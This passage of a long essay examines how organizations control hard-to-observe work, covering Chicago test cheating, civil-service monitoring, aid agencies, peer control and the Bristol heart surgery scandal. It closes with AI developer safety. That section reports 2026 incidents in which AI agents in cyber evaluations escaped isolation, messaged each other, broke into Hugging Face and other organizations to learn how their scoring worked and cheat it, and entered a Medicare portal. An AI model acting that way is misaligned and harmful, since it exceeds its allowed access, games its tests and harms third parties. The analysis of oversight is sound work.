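In the Veterans Affairs scandal of 2014, staff at some hospitals had falsified the waiting times that Washington used to judge them. Ouchi and the economists both advised against relying heavily on such numbers when much of the work is hard to see. Managers often do it anyway, because a legislature or a board wants evidence of progress. Much of the research on schools, ministries and aid agencies supports the warnings, but even a flawed measure can expose neglect that nobody would otherwise notice.

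### Test scores in Chicago

Pupils in Chicago's public schools take a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics every May. Until 1996, teachers and parents used the scores mainly to see how a child was doing. Then the district began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school on probation didn't improve enough, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. The district also began holding back pupils in grades three, six and eight who scored below a minimum.

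*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used every pupil's answer to every test question from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated. Staff could easily cheat because they "cleaned" the answer sheets after the test, erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers before sending them off for scoring.

One was a jump in scores that did not last. Pupils whose teacher has changed their answers know no more than before, so their gains should be unusually small the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, did the same for those pupils' gain a year later, and calculated

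(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks in the middle both times gets 0.5, while one that falls from 0.95 to 0.10 gets 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

The other sign was strange patterns of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were too similar, overall or on particular questions, and whether pupils missed easy questions while getting hard ones right.

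Neither sign proves cheating, since a good teacher can also produce a large gain. But in honest classes the two signs should be nearly unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, about 2.5 classes in every 1,000 would be in the top 5 percent on both by chance. In Chicago, more than 10 were. Jacob and Levitt measured how the signs were related among ordinary classes, assumed the same relationship would hold among the most suspicious ones if nobody cheated, and counted the excess classes as cheating.

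Somebody cheated on at least one of the four tests in an estimated 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms each year, depending on the cutoffs used to identify cheating. The true figure is probably higher, because the detection method misses many cases. When the researchers altered answer sheets themselves, correcting six answers for half of a class, the method caught the change less than 60 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2 percent of simulated classes in which good teaching had raised scores by as much.

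In 2002 the district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous spring. The average rise for the whole city on the original test was 14.3 points.

| Classrooms | Gain on original test | Gain on retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
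| Suspected of cheating to hide weak teaching | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Cheating rose after 1996 in low-scoring classes, which had the most to lose, but not in classes with average or better scores. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.65 percentage points, and the new rule on holding pupils back raised it by about 0.43, from a base of 1.1 percent. (These figures follow from the paper's table, but its text swaps them.) The stakes were fairly small, since the district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during this period.

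Agency theory treats this kind of manipulation as a harm caused by strong incentives, separate from the neglect of unmeasured tasks. It may be the easier of the two to reduce. Jacob and Levitt thought that the safeguards used for college entrance exams would prevent most of this cheating fairly cheaply. Other tricks are harder to stop. Jacob and Levitt cite studies finding that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods, and that some tried to get pupils to eat more calories on test days.

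### Monitoring officials in Nigeria and Ghana

Managers can also respond to unobservable work by watching people more closely. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) studied whether this helps in Nigeria's federal civil service. It used independent engineers' assessments of how complete each of 4,700 public projects was, and a survey of management in the 63 organizations responsible for them. The survey measured how much autonomy officials had and how much their organizations used monitoring and incentives.

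Organizations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, and those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. According to the working-paper version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, an increase of one standard deviation in autonomy was associated with completion rates 18 percent higher, and the same increase in incentives and monitoring with rates 14 percent lower. Overall, 38 percent of the projects never started. In *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, Rasul, Rogger and Williams found the same pattern in 3,600 projects in Ghana.

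The working paper's explanation is close to Holmström and Milgrom's: officials have several tasks, and the incentives are poorly targeted. Supervisors also judge performance partly by opinion, so an official might do better by pleasing the supervisor than by chasing a late contractor.

Nobody assigned these management practices at random. Rasul et al. (2017), in a report on the Ghanaian study, call the Nigerian findings "robust partial correlations", which means they hold after allowing for other measured differences between organizations. A ministry whose projects are failing may attract more monitoring, and one with capable staff may earn more freedom. Either would produce the same pattern even if monitoring did no harm. In a policy brief, Rasul et al. (2017) suggest that civil service reforms that strengthen incentives could backfire. The warning is reasonable, but the studies don't show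 that a ministry would finish more projects if it stopped monitoring. They also combine incentives and monitoring in one measure, so a minister couldn't tell from them which of the two to cut.

The projects also had fairly visible results, because an engineer can inspect a half-built clinic. The organizations were therefore closer to Wilson's craft agencies than to his coping agencies, and their managers could judge results instead of watching people work. If a school or police department gave up monitoring, its managers would have fewer visible results to judge.

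### Discretion in foreign aid

Aid agencies have a harder problem, because their staff work far from headquarters and on vague tasks such as reducing corruption. Honig (2019), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, argues that agencies under political pressure at home control their field staff more tightly because they need figures to show success. Tight control discourages staff from learning things they could not prove to headquarters, such as which official really makes the decisions, because they could not act on that knowledge.

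Honig expected this to matter most in unstable countries. If a minister who supports a youth training project is about to lose his job, an alert field officer will start building ties with career officials. Headquarters may not hear about the problem until the new minister has dropped the project. In the terms of the grid, headquarters is less able to observe the work in such places because it knows less about which actions will succeed.

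Honig tested this on more than 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Evaluators had rated each project's success, and he converted their ratings to a six-point scale. He scored each agency's autonomy using international surveys of donors, which covered matters such as how predictable the agency's aid was and whether it used the recipient country's purchasing systems. A smaller survey of aid experts produced similar scores.

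All the agencies did worse in more fragile states, but the decline was larger for those with less autonomy. The predicted rating for an agency with the least autonomy was more than half a point lower in a country about as fragile as Nigeria than in one about as stable as Armenia. For an agency with the most autonomy, it was about 0.06 points lower.

Honig compared each agency only with itself, because one agency's rating of 4 may not equal another's. The comparison therefore does not show that the autonomous agencies did better in Nigeria. Suppose that, on a common scale, one agency's success fell from 5 to 4.4 between the two countries and another's fell from 4 to 3.9. The second would have coped better with instability but been less successful in both countries.

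The agencies also produced most of the ratings. If the more autonomous ones let their staff rate projects generously in difficult countries, they would appear to cope better than they did. Honig got the same result after accounting for whether project staff, an independent evaluation unit or an outside contractor rated the project, which makes such generous rating a less likely explanation. He also found no sign that agencies with more autonomy chose countries or sectors differently as conditions became less stable. The main weakness is the small number of agencies, each with a single autonomy score for the whole period. Any other lasting difference between them, such as the quality of their field staff, could explain part of the result.

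Honig's interviews in South Africa show how reporting requirements can shape a project. In the mid-2000s, the American and British aid agencies tried to help municipalities manage their money and services better. The American agency sent trainers to hold sessions on set topics and counted attendance, which one person involved called counting "bums on seats". A former head of the project told him that its indicators were easy to count but did not show its impact. The British agency placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on.

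Honig found very little evidence that the American training worked. The British project wasn't very successful either, but it changed how some municipalities operated. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reporting, because a resident adviser is a different service from a day's training. Still, an agency that has to report numbers has a reason to choose the training, since counting attendees is much easier than showing what an adviser changed.

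### The case for measuring anyway

Honig does not think discretion is always better. Tight control may work better where conditions are predictable or everyone needs the same treatment. Field staff with discretion can serve local interests or their own, or make mistakes, and police discretion can leave room for prejudice. Discretion also makes these problems harder to discover.

On the original Chicago test, the teachers suspected of hiding weak teaching had raised reading scores by slightly more than the city average, so those scores would not have worried anyone. On the retest, their pupils' gains were only about half the usual size. Abolishing the test would have stopped the cheating, but Chicago would have lost a way of finding these classes. The retest also protected good teachers whose classes had made gains large enough to look suspicious. Those classes kept almost all of their gains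 when somebody else controlled the test.

A reading test doesn't show whether a teacher encourages curiosity. But if a class has learned half as much reading as usual, the school should find out why, whatever else the teacher does well. The school can use the scores to decide which classes to visit, without attaching a penalty to them. This keeps much of the information and gives teachers less reason to cheat, though some will still be tempted because they want to avoid a visit.

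Monitoring can also improve the work itself. In *Incentives Work* (2012), Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan report an experiment in one-teacher schools in rural India, where teachers were absent about four days in ten. In about half the schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, with a camera that recorded the date and time. The charity that ran the schools paid these teachers by the number of days they attended. Absence was 21 percentage points lower than in the other schools, and pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

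Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of civil servants and aid agencies. The experiment also avoided several of the problems in Chicago. The teachers could not easily fake the photographs, whereas Chicago's school staff handled the answer sheets. Pay did not depend on test scores, so the scores remained a reliable check on whether attendance helped. And a teacher has to be present to do any part of her job, so rewarding attendance did not draw her away from more important work. Holmström and Milgrom's model favors a stronger bonus in cases like this.

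The experiment worked partly because there was so much basic neglect to correct. A school whose teachers already came every day would gain nothing from the cameras, and the photographs would not show its principal which lessons were good. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that test-based accountability can also raise achievement, but tying incentives to results brings back the manipulation that the attendance bonus avoided.

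### Rules as display

An organization may also adopt rules and measures mainly to satisfy outsiders. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organization's formal structure (its departments, policies and programs) from its daily work. They argue that society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and that organizations gain support and money by adopting them, whether or not the structures work. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can better defend itself against a charge of negligence. A hospital has to treat patients by accepted methods, and its standing depends more on doing so than on whether the patients recover.

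The formal rules often fit the work badly because they are general and the work varies. They may also conflict, since they come from different outsiders. An organization that enforced all of them strictly would create a public record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan expect it to separate its formal structure from the work, which they call decoupling. The organization leaves the work to professionals, keeps its goals vague, and treats inspections as a formality. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, and outsiders such as accrediting bodies mostly go along with this because inspecting properly would be more trouble.

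Meyer and Rowan support this argument with examples rather than a test, and some of the examples are out of date. They wrote that schools play down measures of achievement, which was no longer true of Chicago after 1996. But imposing a measure doesn't necessarily end the display, because the measurement can become part of it. A falsified answer sheet gives the district the result it asked for and leaves the teaching unchanged. In Honig's interviews, a person who had worked for several aid contractors said that American reporting requirements tended to leave projects with "some really beautiful reports" and less impact.

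Ouchi cited Meyer and Rowan when he described the research laboratory, but he took a more hopeful view of ceremony. He saw it as a reminder of the aim and defended it against people who regard rituals as useless or even harmful. Both accounts can be true of the same ceremony, because Meyer and Rowan are mostly concerned with how it looks to outsiders, and Ouchi with how it affects the people who take part.

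The disagreement is also smaller than the word "myth" in Meyer and Rowan's subtitle suggests. They wrote that the confidence created by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit to an organization also tend to make things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations are effective overall.

### Telling display from control

Suppose a chemical plant holds a monthly safety meeting at which engineers present their plans and managers give speeches about care. Good attendance and sincere speeches would not show whether the meeting influences anyone's work, because we would expect both even if it were only for display. A refusal to collect performance data would be better evidence of display, since Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to avoid such data. It would still be ambiguous, because Ouchi's laboratory director also has a good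 reason to distrust early figures.

The two accounts differ on what people do when following the aim puts them at a disadvantage and no outsider will find out. If the meetings really keep safety in people's minds, an engineer who attends them should be more likely to stop a job over a doubtful seal than a similar engineer who has never attended one, even with a deadline that afternoon and no inspector due. If the meetings are only for display, there should be no difference between the two. The comparison is needed because the engineer who attends may have been careful before she joined.

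The plant could look through its records for such cases, but finding no stopped jobs could mean either that nobody cares or that engineers fix problems before they get that far. The plant would learn more if a manager secretly added a serious-looking but harmless error to the paperwork for 20 jobs and counted how many the engineers reported. If they missed all 20, they probably don't normally catch more than about 14 percent of such errors, since at that rate they would miss all 20 only about one time in twenty. If they caught most of them, and similar engineers who did not attend the meetings caught few, Ouchi's account would fit the plant better.

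Somebody inside the organization usually has to arrange a test like this. An outsider cannot tell whether staff would follow the rules under pressure just by reading them, whether they are a hospital's procedures or an AI developer's safety framework (its published policy on testing for dangerous capabilities). The test also works only for mistakes that people already know how to recognize. A research director who doesn't know which lines of research are wrong cannot plant one the way a factory manager can plant a wrong seal.

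## Whether shared values keep people on course

A research director may not know which experiments are worth doing, but a chemist's colleagues often have a good idea. Clan control relies on those colleagues to notice when somebody strays from the common aim, and to act. In the cases that researchers have studied closely, colleagues did control each other, sometimes more strictly than a manager would have, but they were much less reliable at noticing when the whole group was going wrong.

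### How colleagues control each other

The process starts with the selection and long training that Ouchi described, which also give people who are unsuited to the work time to leave. After that, coworkers exert most of the daily control.

*Setting the Tone for the Team* (Walter, Kreutzer and Kreutzer, 2021) uses the distinction between direct and indirect peer control. Direct control is open. Colleagues might, for example, praise good work, correct a mistake or report dishonesty. Indirect control means gossiping about colleagues who perform badly, or avoiding them. A surgeon whom other doctors distrust gets fewer referrals, and nobody wants to work with a chemist who has a bad reputation. Colleagues can impose these penalties without the proof that a formal dispute would require, even on somebody who has done nothing wrong.

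Correcting a colleague is unpleasant, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose that ending one member's careless habit is worth 12 units to a team of six, shared equally, and that the awkwardness of raising the matter is as bad as losing 3 units for whoever does it. Each member would gain only 2 units, so nobody speaks up, although the team as a whole would be 9 units better off if someone did. Shared values can solve this if members admire people who speak up. But if they admire people who never make trouble, speaking up becomes even more unpleasant, and members of a close team may correct each other less often than strangers would.

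### The forest rangers

The best-known success is the United States Forest Service of the 1950s, which the political scientist Herbert Kaufman described in *The Forest Ranger* (1960). Each ranger ran a remote district and dealt every day with local people who wanted timber or grazing land. Talking About Organizations' *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector* summarizes the danger as "going native", meaning that a ranger would come to care more about his neighbors' wishes than the Service's. Kaufman studied five districts and found that rangers mostly followed the Service's policies, and did so willingly.

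The Forest Service selected men who would fit in, trained them and encouraged them to identify with it. It also moved them regularly between districts. A ranger who expected to leave in a few years had less reason to do favors for a local rancher, and his lasting friendships were with other foresters.

The Forest Service also monitored its rangers. They had to follow a detailed manual, submit reports and keep official diaries of how they spent each day, to the nearest half hour. The public could appeal against their decisions. Inspectors compared what they found in the district with what the ranger had written. Cecil's *Outline Used for Forest Inspections*, an internal Forest Service document, describes officials who often spent two weeks or more in one district, working alongside the ranger as well as instructing him. Cecil also complained that many supervisors visited their forests with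 no definite plan.

Kaufman's study therefore shows that shared values and close checking can work together, but not that the values would have been enough on their own. The checking may also have done less harm than it would elsewhere because the inspectors were foresters too, so a ranger could regard two weeks with one of them as help from a senior colleague. Another limit, which became important later, is that Kaufman measured success by whether rangers carried out the Service's policies, and they could do that perfectly even if the policies were bad for the forests.

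### Teams that were stricter than their supervisors

*Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), James Barker's study of a small American company that made circuit boards, describes a harsher form of peer control. In 1988 the company removed three levels of management from its factory and let the workers manage themselves in teams. The teams began by agreeing on values, such as taking personal responsibility for shipping orders on time. When a shipment was late, members stayed to finish it because they felt they had promised to.

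Then the company grew and hired workers who had not taken part in those discussions. The existing members turned their values into rules they could teach and enforce. One team told people who kept arriving late that they could lose their jobs if it happened a third time. The team was also always in the room, whereas the one supervisor had often left it. A worker told Barker that he used to be able to chat when the boss was away, but now the whole team was watching him.

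Barker's study is good evidence that peers can enforce a norm, although it covers only one company. But the norms he describes in most detail concern attendance and deadlines, which a supervisor could also have checked. A team that punishes lateness may be no better than a manager at noticing poor judgment.

Later studies have tried to measure the effects of peer control. De Jong, Bijlsma-Frankema and Cardinal (2014), in *Stronger Than the Sum of Its Parts?*, collected data on 41 self-managing healthcare teams from several sources at several points in time. They expected strong norms and peer pressure together to improve performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. The results largely supported this, which makes sense because pressure is of little use when nobody agrees on what to enforce. Members worked harder, partly because peer control increased trust, even though pressure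 from colleagues might seem a sign of distrust. But 41 teams is a small sample, like Kirsch's 32 projects, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Stewart, Courtright and Barrick (2012), in *Peer-Based Control in Self-Managing Teams*, surveyed 587 factory workers in 45 teams. Performance was higher where members thought their teammates had a say in how rewards were divided. Because this kind of peer control involves money, the finding supports giving informed colleagues some power over pay more than it supports Ouchi.

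Other results are less encouraging. Walter and colleagues report that earlier studies of peer control found positive effects on team performance, no significant effect, or effects that depended on circumstances. *Interaction Effects of Peer-Based Control and Leader Goal Orientation on Team Effectiveness* (2025) also calls the findings mixed for teams that have a formal leader. Walter and colleagues' own study of 356 volunteers in 58 regional teams of a nonprofit organization found that measures that make members more satisfied can lower the team's performance, and measures that raise performance can make members less satisfied. The amount of peer control also depended on how managers used formal control and shared values, so managers who want colleagues to correct each other may first have to set an example.

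This fits broader evidence that clan control works best when combined with other controls. Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018), in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, pooled results from many earlier studies and concluded that output, behavior and clan control each make the others more effective, although the effects vary with the type of task.

These studies cannot show whether peer control works when results cannot be observed, because researchers in this field usually define team performance as how well the work meets the standards of the people who review or receive it. If the reviewers share the team's mistaken idea of good work, a team doing harm will score highly. Finding out whether a clan was on course requires cases where the results became known later.

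### When everyone drifts together

The Forest Service became such a case. Demand for timber rose after the Second World War, and by the 1960s the Service was clearcutting (felling every tree in an area at once) on a large scale. On the Bitterroot National Forest in Montana, it bulldozed terraces into steep hillsides to replant them. Local people, including the forest's retired supervisor, protested. In 1970 the Service's own task force found that many of the staff assumed that production took priority over care of the land. A University of Montana committee, led by the dean of forestry, criticized the Service more harshly. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled that clearcutting on another national forest, in West Virginia, violated an 1897 law, and Congress rewrote the law the following year.

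The rangers still believed in their mission and had not come to side with local interests, but they had moved together, and peer correction does not detect that. If foresters correct anyone who differs from the rest, they will stop a ranger who cuts far more timber than his colleagues, but also one who cuts far less. The average can move a long way without any ranger standing out. Kaufman had warned in 1960 that the Service's success in producing conformity might make it slow to respond to new conditions.

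Some of this was a disagreement about aims rather than a mistake. A family that wanted a cheap house in 1960 might have agreed with the foresters, whose training did not qualify them to decide between lumber and scenery. But damage to the soil was a failure by the foresters' own standards. *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later* (Tipple and Wellman, 1991) describes how environmental laws and public involvement opened up a relatively closed system. As a result, the Service lost some of its unity, and outsiders gained a regular way to object.

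### Why colleagues keep quiet

Sometimes members know that something is wrong but don't tell outsiders. John Van Maanen, whose work on city police Sitkin and colleagues summarize, argues that peers have more power over officers' behavior than the formal hierarchy does. An officer who depends on his partner in a fight will hesitate to report him.

A public inquiry led by the lawyer Ian Kennedy estimated that, between 1991 and 1995, the children's heart surgery unit at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England had 30 to 35 more deaths among babies under one year old than a typical unit would have had. The death rate was roughly double that of other English units. The inquiry's 2001 report, *Learning from Bristol*, described people who cared about their patients, but it also described a "club culture" in which a small group held too much power and it was hard to raise concerns openly.

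Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist, joined the Bristol hospital in 1988 and thought operations were taking too long. He began raising concerns in 1990 and collected figures with a colleague, but senior doctors did not act on them for years. In January 1995 the unit operated on an eighteen-month-old boy although several people had urged it not to, and he died. Bolsin later moved to Australia after finding it difficult to continue his career in Britain. A clan is supposed to make people lose standing when they betray its aim, but at Bristol this happened to the person defending the patients.

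The surgeons could explain a bad year by luck or by unusually sick babies. If a unit operates on 50 babies a year and one in eight normally dies, the chance of 12 or more deaths in a year, about double the normal number, is roughly 2 percent. In a country with a dozen such units, the chance that at least one will have a year that bad through luck alone is about one in five. But the chance of a normal unit having 25 or more deaths in two years is only about 1 in 2,000. After two years that bad, luck is a poor explanation, and somebody has to check whether the babies really were sicker. The inquiry found that Bristol had plenty of data, but nobody clearly had the job of acting on it.

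Child deaths are among the most visible results an organization can have. If loyalty and deference could delay action on them for years, laboratory colleagues could easily ignore a doubtful research program whose failure nobody can prove.

Defenders of professional self-regulation can point out that Bolsin was a doctor too. A health official reading the hospital's returns would not have known that the operations were slow, or which comparisons were fair. In Montana, too, foresters led or took part in all three of the main criticisms. Professional training gave these people the knowledge to see the problem and a reason to care about it. This is a strong argument against replacing professionals with inspectors who know only the rules, but a weaker one for leaving a profession alone, because in both cases the insiders made little progress until people outside the organization took up their complaints.

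### Growth and money

Money can weaken a clan even without the turnover that Ouchi warned about, because it changes who applies. Suppose half of the applicants to a laboratory share its aim, and its interviewers judge this correctly four times out of five. Then 80 percent of the people it hires will share the aim. If high salaries attract many more applicants, so that only one in five shares the aim, the same interviewers will turn away a larger share of applicants, but only 50 percent of the people they hire will share it. Any organization that quickly becomes rich faces this risk, including AI developers.

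Money can also change people who already work in an organization. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen recruited graduates straight from college, trained them together on its own campus in Illinois and was known for strict auditing. By the 1990s much of the industry's growth came from consulting, often for companies that the firms also audited. In 2000 Enron, an energy company, paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's experts on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. Enron went bankrupt that December after admitting that it had overstated its profits.

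It is hard to say how much consulting was to blame, since a firm that sold only audits would still have wanted to keep a client worth $25 million a year. Andersen still had its training, its traditions and at least one expert who applied the old standard, but applying it could now cost the firm a great deal of money.

### Whether clans can still form

Clan control depends on people spending time together, but many people now work apart or for several employers. A freelancer with five clients has little reason to absorb the values of any of them. Clan control is therefore weakest for temporary staff and contractors, even when their work is too complex for a client to judge.

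Remote work by permanent employees is a less clear case. In a 2022 study of more than 61,000 Microsoft employees, Longqi Yang and colleagues found that the shift to remote work in 2020 made collaboration networks more static and reduced connections between parts of the company. Small clans may survive in such a company even if the company as a whole stops being one, because people can be loyal to the eight colleagues they speak to every day while knowing little about what people elsewhere in the company need or fear. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that those who sat near their teammates received roughly a fifth more comments on their code. Distance therefore reduces some of the correction a clan depends on, at least for work like this.

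Flexible work can also help a clan by persuading its members to stay. In an experiment with about 1,600 employees of the Chinese travel company Trip.com, Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang let half of them, chosen by their birthdays, work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third, and the researchers found no harm to performance reviews or promotions over the next two years. Employees who work from home two days a week can still meet regularly, so the Microsoft and Trip.com results are compatible. Together they suggest that a stable staff who meet regularly can still form a clan, but that employees who rarely meet will find it harder to form one across the whole company.

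Employers may try to make up for distance with software that records what people do on their computers, but this does not help a manager who cannot tell good work from bad. Knowledge workers may still face bureaucracy, even where shared values are strong. *Cages in tandem* (2004) describes a large technology and management consultancy that had strong shared values as well as formal personnel procedures and pressure to perform. Self-managing teams are also not always very innovative, as Khanagha (2021) points out in *Mitigating the dark side of agile teams*.

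### What a clan needs from outside

Members of a clan have trouble noticing an error that they all make, so they need somebody to compare them with another group. At Bristol, nobody with the power to act made that comparison until 1995. The person who makes it must understand the work well enough to know which differences matter, and should not depend on the clan for a job or a reference. For example, a forestry dean could criticize the Forest Service more safely than a young ranger could.

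Members who see a problem also need someone outside the organization to tell. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, instead of to the aviation regulator. The regulator agreed not to fine or suspend pilots for most unintentional violations that they report promptly. These reports give the regulator information that only pilots have, because most near misses leave no wreckage to investigate.

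People at Bristol had figures and did not act on them, so information alone would not have been enough. Somebody outside also needs the authority to stop the work while others find out what is wrong. In 1995 outside experts reviewed the unit and a new surgeon took over. Paul Aylin and colleagues (2004) found that Bristol's death rate for open-heart operations on babies under one fell from 29 percent in 1991–95 to 3 percent in 1999–2002, while the rate at other English units fell from 12 to 4 percent. The new surgeon may deserve most of the credit, but the hospital had gone for years without making such a change.

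A research laboratory has no measure like a death rate that it can compare with other laboratories'. It can usually get only the opinions of other experts, which are less informative if those experts trained in the same places as the laboratory's members and share their beliefs. The members would learn more from a competent critic who thinks their whole approach is wrong, but they will probably find her the easiest to dismiss.

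## How much of an AI developer's safety can be seen

Safety at a company that develops artificial intelligence covers at least four kinds of outcome, and some of them are fairly easy to see. Nobody knows for certain how to make a powerful AI model safe, and the accidents that people fear most have not happened. If safety meant only preventing those accidents, the company would resemble Ouchi's research laboratory, and its managers could see neither whether their safety staff do good work nor whether it succeeds.

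Questions about an AI developer's safety can concern incidents that have already occurred, such as a model breaking into another company's computers during a test. They can also concern dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if asked, such as attacking a bank's network. A model's disposition to misbehave is how likely it is to do harmful things that nobody asked for. Other questions concern catastrophes that have not happened, such as a model helping terrorists start a pandemic.

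### Catastrophes that have not happened

The pessimistic view is right about catastrophes, because a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low, as it was for the two chemical plants in the opening section. A developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904).

To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 percent, an inspector needs a quiet record so long that a developer with a 1 percent risk would have only a 5 percent chance of producing it. The number of years, n, has to satisfy

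0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300. That means 300 years of one developer or 30 years of ten developers. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 developer-years. Ten quiet years rule out only a yearly risk above about 26 percent.

This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is unlikely while models keep improving. If the annual risk instead started at 0.1 percent and doubled every year, the developer would have a 97 percent chance of getting through the first five years without a catastrophe, followed by a 21 percent chance of one in the next three.

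The calculation also assumes that developers' risks are independent, but developers copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. If ten developers would all fail for the same reason, 30 years without a catastrophe at any of them is closer to 30 observations than to 300, and would rule out only a yearly risk above about 10 percent. Any record that people can consult will also contain no catastrophe that killed everyone, however high the risk was.

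### Incidents that have occurred

By late 2026 there were several smaller incidents to examine. In July, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well some of its models could attack computer systems. Each copy ran as an agent, working through a long task on its own, in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

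OpenAI allowed an investigation on its premises by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one employee of Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. The investigators had a nearly complete record of what the agents did, including their written reasoning, so they did not have to infer this from a statistic.

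But Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident also lists much earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own system. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders who handled that incident did not realize that agents were communicating, or why it mattered. As at the Bristol hospital, some people saw the problem before anyone with the authority to stop it understood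 it.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which models had broken into real organizations. A misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the test environment connected to the internet.

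In its own search, OpenAI found that on June 19 an agent researching spending on medicines had got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It also found activity involving three other Australian agencies, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agents saw anyone's medical records.

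| Incident | When it happened | When the developer recognized it | When the developer told the victim | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30, from Anthropic |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the Australian government |

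The developers found the Anthropic and Medicare breaches only because they went looking. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. But once Anthropic decided to search all the runs, it took two days. By then, the evidence from April had been in its records for about three months.

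The victims were less able to notice, because a victim sees only what happens on its own computers, and an agent that reads some files and leaves may look much like an ordinary visitor. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had detected anything. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

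### What outsiders learn, and when

Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them about breaches. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach at least 29 days before it first messaged the agency. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The government then lost more time. ACS's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where staff found the message a day and a half later. They did not confirm the weakness until September 15, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until September 19. Even after someone has seen a problem, then, news of it can be held up at every later step.

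Other delays were longer. In September OpenAI published six reports of misbehavior by its models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that one case happened eleven months earlier, in October 2025, and that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months late. OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six or 12 business days for simpler cases but none for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

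Public registers of incidents don't solve this problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one of them, is a machine-written summary of events Anthropic had already disclosed. Counting such entries would partly measure how honest developers are, so a company that searches thoroughly and publishes everything it finds could look more dangerous than one that never checks.

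An outside reviewer could estimate how many incidents a developer has missed by searching the same records without knowing what the developer found. Suppose the developer finds six incidents and the reviewer finds five, three of which the developer also found. The reviewer has found half of the developer's incidents, so she has probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of ten. Together they have found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. If they search with similar software, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. But even a rough estimate would be more informative than the developer's own count.

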